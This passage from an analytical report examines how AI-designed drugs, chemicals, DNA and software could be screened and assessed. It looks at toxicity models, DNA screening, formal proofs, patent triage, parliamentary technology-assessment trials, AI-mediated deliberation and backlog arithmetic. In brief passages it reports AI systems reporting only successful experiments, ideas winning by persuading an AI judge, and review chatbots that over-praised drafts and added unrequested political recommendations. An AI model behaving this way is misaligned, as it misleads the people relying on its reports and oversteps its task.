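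The last assumption is the most doubtful for anything physical. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, an AI system that designs it in a day shortens the whole process from ten years to eight. To make the process ten times faster, the developer would also need to finish testing in a year. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a biological target and design a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, then more than three years to get the first trial results on whether the drug helped patients. In that 71-person trial, patients on the highest dose breathed better after 12 weeks, but only larger and longer trials can establish how well the drug works.

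Robots can remove part of the delay. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments with animals are much harder to automate. Robots also don't shorten the time cells need to grow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains where experiments are slow, but they also think AI will expand industry very quickly, which could provide more laboratories and factories. This is a serious reply, because many long tests can run at the same time. With enough money, equipment and volunteers, companies could start a thousand eight-year trials in the same year. Regulators would see little change for most of that time and then receive all the results together.

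Better designs could also increase the number of useful products without shortening trials. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials and AI raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials will produce twice as many medicines. Slow testing makes a tenfold acceleration in medicine or materials unlikely in the near term, but the number of products that reach a regulator could still increase greatly.

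Mathematics and software face less of this delay because computers can check many results immediately. But Thang Luong, who leads work on mathematical AI at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

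## Automated screening of individual designs in the 2020s

If AI systems produce designs faster than people can review them, machines could do some of the reviewing. Computers and robots already check large numbers of chemicals, DNA orders and computer programs. Each check tests for something much narrower than whether an invention is safe.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
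| Toxicity model | A molecule's structure | Similar chemicals with known results were mostly harmless |
| Robotic cell tests | A dissolved sample of the chemical | The cells did not react in those tests at those doses |
| DNA order screening | The ordered sequence and the customer's details | The order matches no listed threat and the customer appears genuine |
| Formal proof | A program and a written property | The program always has that property, on the assumptions of the proof |

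### Predicting toxicity

EPA's reviewers often judge a new chemical by similar, better-studied ones, and computer models can do the same on a much larger scale. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues built such a model from safety files that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency on about 10,000 chemicals. The model describes each molecule as a list of small structural features, finds the known chemicals that share most of them, and predicts hazards from those chemicals' test results.

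Across nine kinds of hazard, the model was right 80 to 95 per cent of the time, with toxic and harmless chemicals weighted equally. By comparison, when laboratories repeated the same standard animal test on the same chemical, they got the same answer 78 to 96 per cent of the time. Other modellers objected that the team had not cleaned its data carefully enough, so the model's accuracy may be lower than it appeared.

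Cell tests produce new evidence instead of reusing old results. EPA started the ToxCast programme in 2007 and joined NIH a year later in a larger one, Tox21, which FDA also entered. Tox21's robots have tested about 10,000 substances. A robot adds each dissolved sample at several concentrations to living cells in plates with 1,536 tiny wells. Instruments record whether the cells die or the chemical switches on a particular gene, and software estimates the lowest concentration that had an effect.

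These tests work well when toxicologists know which mechanism to look for. In 2015 Patience Browne and colleagues at EPA combined 18 tests of whether a chemical acts on the oestrogen receptor. The combined result was correct for 86 to 93 per cent of well-studied reference chemicals, and EPA agreed to accept such results for 1,812 chemicals in place of some older laboratory and animal tests.

The cell tests did much worse at predicting disease in general. Russell Thomas and colleagues used more than 600 tests from ToxCast's first phase and 84 statistical methods to predict 60 kinds of harm seen in animals. They reported in 2012 that the predictions were poor, except for one effect on an enzyme that nerves need, and no better than predictions from chemical structure alone. They also found that some earlier studies had exaggerated their success because the researchers chose the most informative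 tests using the same chemicals on which they later tried their models.

EPA scientists have since used cell tests for an easier task, estimating the lowest dose at which a chemical has any effect. In 2020, Katie Paul Friedman and colleagues published a comparison of that dose with the dose that harmed animals for 448 chemicals. For 89 per cent, the cell tests gave the lower dose, so a regulator who relied on them would have been at least as cautious as one who relied on animal tests. But the gap was often around a hundredfold, so the regulator would also have restricted many chemicals far more than the animal results justified. The other 11 per cent, which harmed animals at doses below the cell-test estimate, included a disproportionate number of insecticides that poison the nerves.

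Newer tests measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, or photograph stained cells to look for changes in shape, so researchers don't have to specify the mechanism of harm in advance. But some designs still cannot be screened. Tox21 samples have to dissolve in a particular solvent, and most structure models cover only carbon-based molecules, so neither method suits a battery compound that is a metal oxide powder. Many cell tests lack the liver enzymes that turn some harmless chemicals into toxic ones. Exposing a dish of cells for a day or two cannot show whether a worker who breathes the powder for 20 years will develop a tumour.

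### DNA orders

An AI-designed gene is only a text file until a laboratory has the DNA, which it usually orders from a company. This lets someone outside the laboratory check the design. The company compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that AI-designed sequences exposed a gap in the screening software and that developers have partly repaired it. There is little public evidence of how often screening fails in practice, because suppliers have largely vouched for their own screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 goal of having 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

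On 5 November 2026, the White House issued stricter rules, which take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit security organisation NTI, explains the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. They must use screening software that NIST has verified, and NIST will also run its own tests of the software and the suppliers.

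The rules also cover benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The US requirements do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the US requirements may also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

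A clean result means only that the order resembles no listed threat. An AI-designed gene editor meant as a treatment should pass, but it might cut the wrong gene in a patient. The FDA has to use other evidence to find out whether it does.

### Proving that software has a property

Testing a program checks only the inputs it is run on, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes the desired property in a precise mathematical language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program has the property, and a small checking program verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this suits AI well, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Invalid proofs waste computer time but have almost no chance of being accepted.

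Formal proofs of a program's security properties used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove such properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to open-source code to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic took 239 of these tests and restated each as the requirement that the compiled program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a checker called Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks.

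In *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the Russian technology site OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion. Nobody is going to read all of them, but that isn't necessary if the checker is sound. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow the memory set aside for them.

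The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Anthropic also failed to prove some of its targets. Far more computers in use have x86 processors, which are harder to model. The security firm Zellic has started working on those. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the firm believes is the first published proof covering a whole x86 program as it runs under Linux.

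A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A program proven never to crash can still work incorrectly, for example by letting a customer spend the same money twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs of this kind, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

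A proof can rule out such a bug if someone states the rule, but it is easy to state too little. For example, if the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026, *The proof is in the spec*), who work for a firm that sells verification, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and on which assumptions.

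AI can also help to write the properties, though less reliably. In a May 2026 test that ScienceToStartup summarises, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of a set of programming problems, but only 81.3 per cent also passed stricter scoring. The error rate was therefore about 1 to 19 per cent, depending on the scoring, far higher than the chance that a proof checker accepts a false proof.

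When people have already written a full description of what software should do, a proof can show that the code follows it. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressing data, follows the format's published standard, which is a much stronger result than proving that the code never crashes. But a proof doesn't show whether anyone should use the program, since code that breaks a bank's encryption could also be proved never to crash.

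### Machine predictions and patent examiners

Toxicity models and DNA screeners usually pass difficult cases to a person, so it matters how well people and machines judge together. Patent examination offers some evidence. *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?* (Zheng, 2025) reports that US applications rose from 345,732 in 2001 to 643,303 in 2018 without a proportional increase in examiners, who spend only about 19 hours on each.

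Zheng trained an algorithm on past applications to predict how often later patents would cite an invention, a standard measure of patent quality. The algorithm used features such as the application's wording, its similarity to earlier patents and its technical field. Its choices were hard to compare with the examiners' because nobody can count citations to a patent that the office never granted.

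Zheng got around this because the office assigns applications within each field almost at random, so lenient and strict examiners receive applications of similar quality. If each group received 1,000 applications, and the lenient examiners granted 700 while the strict ones granted 500, the algorithm would remove the 200 it rated lowest from the lenient group's 700, leaving 500 patents in each group. In the real data, the patents that lenient examiners and the algorithm chose together received 26 per cent more citations than those that strict examiners chose alone.

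Another version of the algorithm, trained only to imitate examiners' past decisions, still produced a gain of about 17 per cent. Busy examiners also disagreed with the algorithm more often, both when they granted patents and when they refused them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from applying the office's usual standards consistently when examiners are short of time.

This is fairly good evidence that a machine can help by checking patents after a hurried examiner has. But Zheng applied the algorithm to old decisions, and no examiner used it. The comparison also tested only whether the algorithm could remove weak patents that examiners had granted, not whether it could rescue good applications they had refused. Citations are a poor guide to safety, since a patent for a dangerous product may receive many of them. Zheng also mentions research by Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, who found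 that automated searches for earlier inventions can be biased when they are given incomplete information, and that human expertise helps to correct this.

### Designs unlike anything before

Formal proof can be used to check completely new code because it does not rely on resemblance to earlier programs. Few other new ideas can be checked so exactly. Toxicity models rely on data on similar chemicals, and DNA screening relies on comparison with known threats.

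*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research, mainly on AI itself, and the methods people use to evaluate the systems' ideas. Some evaluations withhold a published finding from the system and test whether it can reach the same one. Others check whether existing data support a hypothesis, or run a statistical test that could refute it. All of these methods need something that already exists, such as a known answer, a dataset or an experiment that is ready to run.

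A new idea may have none of these. Ding and colleagues therefore conclude that the most valuable ideas are "precisely the ones the current audit infrastructure cannot certify". They think the only honest way to check one is to do the expensive experiment. Mathematics is a partial exception because a computer can confirm a result, though people still have to decide whether it is interesting.

Their conclusion comes from analysing how the evaluations work, not from measuring how often they fail. It concerns whether an idea is correct, while an assessor of inventions wants to know whether a product is safe, but the same difficulty arises with safety. A toxicity model can still produce a prediction for a molecule that resembles nothing in its training data. The better models also report how far the molecule is from that data, so the assessor at least knows when not to rely on the prediction.

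Automated assessment could also discourage unfamiliar work. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that AI may reward grant proposals and papers that resemble past work if institutions use it carelessly to judge them. A screen that rejects any design it cannot recognise would similarly favour familiar inventions, but it would be the cautious choice where a mistake could kill people.

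Outsiders often can't check the results of AI research even when the methods exist. Ding and colleagues found that, of 24 working systems, 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released the records needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported how they checked that a result was new, although that figure is less certain because the people classifying the papers disagreed about it more often.

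### Designing to pass the test

Researchers usually measure a screen's error rate on designs that were not made to get past it. That rate is a poor guide when a designer can keep trying. Suppose a screen wrongly passes one dangerous design in 100. If a developer submits 300 different dangerous designs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 95 per cent. A designer who sees a score after each attempt may need far fewer attempts, because the scores show which changes help.

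This can happen without any intention to deceive. A company might ask an AI system for 10,000 possible solvents and keep the 20 with the lowest predicted toxicity. Some of the 20 will have low toxicity, but others will be there because the model underestimated their toxicity. The more solvents the company screens, the more the best scores are likely to overstate the safety of the solvents it keeps.

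Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that rank research ideas by having one AI model judge another's work. The winning ideas may be the ones that persuade the judge, whether or not they are true. An AI system can also run many experiments and report only the one that worked, so readers can't tell that the result may be due to chance.

People designed products to pass tests long before AI did. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University had already noticed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. They succeeded because they were independent of the company and their test did not look like the official one.

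Hidden tests work on the same principle. In 2014 the Tox21 programme invited teams to predict how chemicals would behave in 12 of its cell tests. The teams could see how their models scored on about 300 compounds, but the organisers ranked the models on about 650 others whose results they had withheld. Given one active and one inactive compound, the winning model rated the active one higher about 85 per cent of the time. A score on withheld compounds is a fairer measure than a score on compounds that the teams had used to adjust their models.

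A hidden test becomes less useful with reuse because every score reveals something about it. An assessor can slow this by limiting the number of submissions and reporting only a pass or a fail. Requiring developers to disclose failed attempts also helps, since a pass on the first try is much stronger evidence than a pass on the three-hundredth. Under these rules, however, honest developers learn less about how to make a rejected design safer.

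Independent assessors help most when they use different methods. If two checks each miss one dangerous design in 100 for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in 10,000. But two toxicity models trained on the same animal studies will make many of the same mistakes, so using both may add little. An AI model may also be unreliable at assessing its own work. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct from flawed results produced by a chemistry assistant built on GPT-4. For software, someone other than the program's author should preferably decide what to prove, because the author may choose a property that is too easy to satisfy.

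Physical trials are harder to game, because an animal's reaction to a chemical does not depend on what a computer model predicted. They still need careful design, as the Volkswagen case showed, and someone has to interpret the measurements. Because trials are slow and expensive, the automated score usually determines which designs get one. Laboratories could also test a few designs at random, including some that the screen rejected, to learn how often the screen is wrong.

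## AI in expert assessment and public deliberation in the 2020s

Expert offices and citizen panels study questions that testing a single battery can't answer, such as what cheap storage would do to electricity bills and whether people would accept the result. These studies often take a year or more. Since 2024, several assessment bodies have tried to speed them up with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

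### Finding the evidence

An assessor must first find out what researchers already know. AI does this best in medicine, where a systematic review gathers every study that meets fixed criteria on a narrow question. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reports tests of otto-SR, a system that selects studies and extracts their data. Otto-SR kept about 97 of every 100 studies that belonged in a review, while pairs of human reviewers kept about 82. The system extracted data correctly 93 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people.

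The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 medical reviews in two days, work the team estimated would take about 12 work-years by hand. According to a later version of the abstract, the system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. Two people checked the system's output before the team recalculated the results. In three reviews, the recalculation changed whether a finding was statistically significant.

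Stricter scoring gives a lower figure. *ReviewPilot* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the items a newer system extracted matched the reference answer completely and also came with a passage that software could find in the source paper. Someone still had to read the passage to check whether it supported the answer.

Technology assessments ask broader questions, and researchers disagree more about which studies matter. In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, had two junior researchers separately review how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity. Only one of them could use AI. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, recorded how long each phase took:

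| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

AI cut the time spent on analysis by more than half. But the government departments that received the drafts thought the AI-assisted one was weaker, so it needed more revision, and the total time fell by only 23 per cent. The final reviews were similar in quality, although each included about 20 studies and they shared only four. Egan and colleagues attribute the small overlap partly to the search tools and partly to the researchers' judgement. Only one person worked with AI and one without, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, and AI has improved greatly since. The small overlap still shows how hard it would be to notice that an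 AI tool had left out an important study on a subject this broad.

In a pilot for Britain's foreign ministry between October 2024 and March 2025, AI helped researchers get to know a subject but was less effective at quickly producing relevant, verifiable evidence, especially on complex questions (Avis, Ball and colleagues, *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews*, 2026).

### Trials in parliamentary offices

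The most relevant trials come from bodies that do technology assessment themselves. The Norwegian Board of Technology tried AI on 35 of its own tasks, including horizon scanning, writing scenarios and consulting "virtual expert groups", and described the trials in *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (2026). Project managers reported how each attempt affected reliability, relevance, legitimacy and the time they spent. They found AI useful for discussing early ideas and for summaries, translations and meeting notes. But the board concluded that AI had improved productivity and overall quality less than expected. These findings are staff impressions from 2025, not measurements, and newer models may do better.

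The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) has experimented with AI since 2024. To look for trends in infrastructure, its staff used software to sort more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper items by topic, and a language model to summarise the topics. Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* that the method helped them check their manual search and find gaps in it, but also produced false results, which took a long time to check.

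This method can help assessors map the effects of a technology that people already discuss. It is less useful for a new battery compound, because nobody has yet posted about their experience with it. A language model can still suggest possible effects by analogy with older technologies, but there is little evidence on how good its suggestions are. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied even the narrower question of whether models can predict which scientific papers will influence technology.

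Drafting is perhaps what language models currently do best in policymaking, according to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026). However, the old US office could already list policy options but was weak at analysing them. A chatbot can, in a minute, list ten ways to regulate a battery, but an analyst still needs evidence on what each would cost and whether it would work.

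For the review stage, TAB built three chatbots to comment on drafts. One played a scientific advisory board, one a policy adviser and one a "societal sounding board" of people from different parts of society. Staff from several European offices tried them on a real report in October 2025. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition, hype and unclear wording. But they also missed problems, praised the text too much and added unrequested political recommendations. Some staff thought the chatbots took more time than they saved.

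Mehler and colleagues found clear savings on small, repetitive tasks such as translation but no significant saving on complex ones, because checking the output took expertise and a lot of time. In early interviews, TAB staff said that AI led to more text, which they then needed AI to process.

No audit agency appears to have published a comparable trial. *Addressing Generative AI in Technology Assessment and Scientific Policy Advice* (2025), a poster by German researchers, covers the views of GAO and bodies in Britain, Finland and Norway on AI rather than test results.

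### SciAtlas

Other researchers have built systems that judge new ideas directly. SciAtlas, from May 2026, is one of the most elaborate. The paper (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that links more than 43 million scientific papers to their authors, subjects and keywords, and to published peer reviews where these exist.

Given a research idea, the system first finds the papers, keywords and people that best match it. It then spreads a relevance score from these matches along their links. A paper that uses quite different words from the idea can therefore score highly if it is linked to many relevant papers. At each step, a fixed share of the score returns to the starting points, which keeps the search from drifting into unrelated fields.

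A language model then splits the idea into claims about its motivation, method, experiments and impact, and collects evidence on each. It draws up criteria that fit the idea and uses real researchers' publications to write profiles of suitable reviewers. Finally, it reviews the idea as each profiled reviewer might and combines the reviews into a list of strengths, weaknesses and suggested changes.

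The team tested SciAtlas on 349 ideas from published, rejected and unpublished research. They used three language models to compare SciAtlas's reports with those of five other methods. SciAtlas won 68 to 79 per cent of comparisons with three specialised systems, and more than 96 per cent of comparisons with two simpler ones.

In a second test, the team used each system's feedback to revise ideas on 50 topics in AI research. The ideas revised with SciAtlas ranked first, with an average score of 1,179 on Elo, a rating system best known from chess, compared with 1,146 for the runner-up. On the usual Elo scale, a lead that small means winning about 55 per cent of the time.

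These results show that other AI models rate SciAtlas's reports highly, but not that the ideas it favors succeed in the laboratory or that human experts would agree with its assessments. SciAtlas also rates the quality of research, not its effects on society. It might detect that another team had already tried a similar battery compound, or that the proposed experiment lacked a control, but its criteria do not cover who will mine the metal or pay for the electricity grid.

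### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help members of the public reach a judgement together. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiment took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents.

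Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model wrote several possible group statements, and a second predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The system showed the group the most promising statement. The members did not talk to one another but criticised the statement in writing, and the system then revised it.

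To compare AI with human mediators, the researchers asked some participants to write group statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements just over 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show that AI would do better than a trained facilitator.

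Groups were less divided after the process than before. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later article by Tessler's team, adds that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities and others would call it a distortion, but the participants had not chosen it.

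The participants also had much less information than a Danish panel, since they spent no weekends studying the subject and had no experts to question. The experiment is therefore better evidence about finding wording that people can accept than about forming a considered view of an unfamiliar technology.

### Later trials with real participants

Later projects used AI to handle far more contributions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in a consultation about its future, casting more than a million votes on about 4,000 of residents' ideas. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. Few local governments could have paid staff to read and group so much material quickly. But residents chose whether to take part, so the high turnout doesn't make the result representative.

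AI may also discourage some people from taking part in public deliberation. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported on a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it. The effect was strongest among people who were already sceptical of AI. Participants did not try a real system, and doing so might change their minds. If it doesn't, a panel on AI-generated inventions that used an AI moderator could lose many of the people most likely to object to the inventions.

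*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* therefore explores giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This would save participants a lot of time, but they would miss arguments that might have changed their minds.

### Simulated citizens

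Some researchers ask a language model how people would answer instead of asking the people themselves, and the model's answers can be close to theirs. In a study published in 2024 by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 1,052 Americans each gave a two-hour interview, and a language model used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart. The model's answers matched a person's first answers about 85 per cent as often as the person's second answers did. For example, if someone gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, the model would be right about 68 per cent of the time.

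That method still requires a long interview with every person. Simulations from a short description are cheaper but less reliable. James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as Americans of a given age, race, party and other traits, and compared the results with a real national survey. The average answers were similar to the survey's, but the simulated people's answers varied less than real people's. Nearly half of the statistical links between people's characteristics and their opinions also differed significantly from those in the survey. The same instructions produced different results a few months later.

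Both weaknesses matter for technology assessment. An ordinary poll can easily find the average view of a new battery, but assessors consult the public partly to hear from the few people who see a problem everyone else has missed. A simulation that makes people too alike tends to leave those people out.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) combine real and simulated opinion in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They began with short stories about harm from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. No panel could discuss every combination, so a language model rewrote the stories as if a given set of actions were in force. A model adjusted to match ratings from real people then estimated how severe and widespread the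 remaining harm would be.

The method gives each set of actions a score:

score = α × fall in perceived harm − β × cost + γ × public support

Barnett and colleagues estimated the costs themselves and took the ratings of public support from real people. The policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. With equal weights, the search selected a few low-cost, popular actions, but it selected many more actions when the researchers gave harm the most weight.

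This is a sensible way to find options worth discussing, and it shows the value judgements as numbers that people can argue about. But the harm falls only in stories written by a language model. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual harm, and that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. They also warn that language models are worse at representing particular groups, especially marginalised ones, than at estimating averages.

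### Shared blind spots

An AI assessor may overlook the same things as the AI system that produced the invention. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents which look independent may share a model, training data and errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. Suppose a model designs the battery compound around a metal from a region that its training data barely covers. A copy of the model asked to list the social effects may well miss what mining would do to the towns there, and ten more copies would probably miss it too.

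Törnberg suggests using reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. These steps are worth taking but may not be enough. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

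Commercial interests could add to the problem. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) worry about depending on AI companies whose values may differ from those of independent research. The same company could sell both the system that invents a product and the one that assesses it.

Human experts also share blind spots, and citizens can expose them, as the Danish panel of 2003 did with the economists. People who live near a mine or work in a battery factory may know things that no model can learn from text because nobody has written them down. A small panel will also miss a good deal, but it is less likely to miss what the model misses.

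### Which steps AI can shorten

Supporters of AI have a good case wherever clerical work causes the delay. AI can search for studies, translate papers, sort thousands of comments and produce a first draft in hours. It could also help people participate if they speak another language or find long documents difficult. In a Danish-style consensus conference, it could draft the introductory material and, on the last night, help the panel word its report.

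The citizens' eight days are much harder to cut, because they spend most of that time learning, questioning experts and arguing with one another. Without this, the result is closer to an opinion poll. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a related criticism of the Habermas Machine by Volpe. He argues that a system that searches for the statement most people will accept treats agreement as the goal, whereas Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce agreement. The objection applies partly to the Danish panels, which also tried to agree on a text, but their members reached the wording through their own discussion and could refuse to accept it.

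Someone must also be accountable for a judgement. TAB (2025) lets its staff use AI for many tasks, but its guidelines accept only humans as authors and forbid automated decisions in evaluating reports and expert opinions. A member of parliament can ask an author why a report plays down a risk and take the answer into account next time. A chatbot can also give an explanation, but nobody is then responsible for the mistake.

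Checking also takes time, though better models may shorten it. Elected members are less likely to decide faster. *Generative AI in policy-oriented technology assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a group of German members of parliament chooses TAB's subjects by consensus, comments on each report and must approve it by consensus before publication. AI could give them a draft months earlier, but they would still have to read it and agree to publish it.

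## How much each method could handle, and proposals for combining them

Language models may save an assessment office weeks or months on a report. How much that helps depends on how many inventions the office has to assess.

### Capacity and backlog

The Office of Technology Assessment issued about 750 publications in about 22 years, or about 34 a year. In fiscal 1995 it had $21.3 million and could employ at most 143 permanent staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. That comes to about four staff-years and $0.6 million per publication, or roughly $1 million in 2019 prices.

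These figures are rough, since the publications ranged from short background papers to two-year studies, and four staff-years is an undercount because it leaves out contractors' work. If the four main staff of the genome study worked on it for the full 19 months, that report alone took about six staff-years.

To cover 1,000 proposals a year at this rate, the office would have needed to be 29 times as large, with about 4,200 permanent staff and a budget of nearly $1 billion in 2019 prices. By comparison, GAO, which audits the whole federal government, has about 3,500 employees.

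An office that stayed the same size would build up a backlog:

backlog next year = backlog this year + new proposals − finished assessments

If the office receives 1,000 proposals a year and finishes 34 assessments, its backlog grows by 966 a year. After five years, 4,830 proposals are waiting, and at that rate the last of them will wait 142 years. In the British trial of AI-assisted evidence reviews, AI cut the hours by 23 per cent. The same saving would raise the office's output from 34 assessments a year to 44, and the backlog would still grow by 956 a year.

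A backlog also persists when an agency completes reviews only as fast as new requests arrive. In fiscal 2024, EPA completed about as many full reviews of new chemicals as companies requested.

The methods differ enormously in speed:

| Method | Recorded pace | Time for 1,000 proposals | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conferences | 22 in 16 years | About 730 years | What informed citizens think of a field |
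| GAO's long assessments | 6 in 2024 | About 170 years | Wider effects and policy options |
| The old US office's publications | 34 a year | 29 years | Wider effects and policy options |
| EPA's full reviews | 216 in fiscal 2024 | Under 5 years | Health and environmental risks of one chemical |
| FDA's 510(k) clearances | About 3,000 a year | 4 months | Whether a device is equivalent to one already on sale |

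The fast methods are fast because they examine few of a technology's effects. The FDA could clear 1,000 devices in four months without learning how the devices would change hospitals or insurance premiums.

The main limits on citizen panels are people's time and how much parliaments will read. Running 1,000 panels would take 14,000 citizens about eight days each and require at least 12,000 appearances by experts, and no parliament would read the 1,000 resulting reports. Money is less of a limit, since at $70,000 to $200,000 each, 1,000 panels would cost much less than 1,000 expert reports.

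### Sorting proposals before review

Triage means sorting proposals by likely risk so that only some get a full review. Suppose AI systems propose 100,000 inventions in a year, 100 of them dangerous. Suppose also that an automated screen catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900.

The screen flags 95 of the 100 dangerous proposals, but it also flags 1,998 harmless ones. Only about one flagged proposal in 22 is dangerous, because harmless proposals are so much more common.

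This screen removes 98 per cent of the work, which is a great help to a product regulator. At EPA's pace, reviewers would need nearly ten years for the 2,093 that remain. The old US office would have needed about 60. A second screen can reduce the work or the misses, but not both. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the results are:

| Rule for sending a proposal to full review | Proposals to review | Dangerous ones missed |
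|---|---|---|
| One screen flags it | 2,093 | 5 |
| Both screens flag it | 130 | About 10 |
| Either screen flags it | 4,056 | Fewer than 1, on average |

Choosing among these rules means deciding how many missed dangers to accept in order to save a year of specialists' time, and a computer cannot make that judgment. The example also overstates how well the screen would work, because real toxicity models make more mistakes than this, and two models may make many of the same ones.

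### When one miss is too many

Five misses may be tolerable if people can notice the harm and stop it. A battery that sometimes catches fire will injure people, but the maker can recall it, the victims can sue, and engineers will know what to look for next time. Society already accepts some failures of this kind from drugs, cars and aircraft because the alternative is to do without them.

Some inventions might leave no chance to correct a mistake. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far through luck, and that they could not un-invent it if they did.

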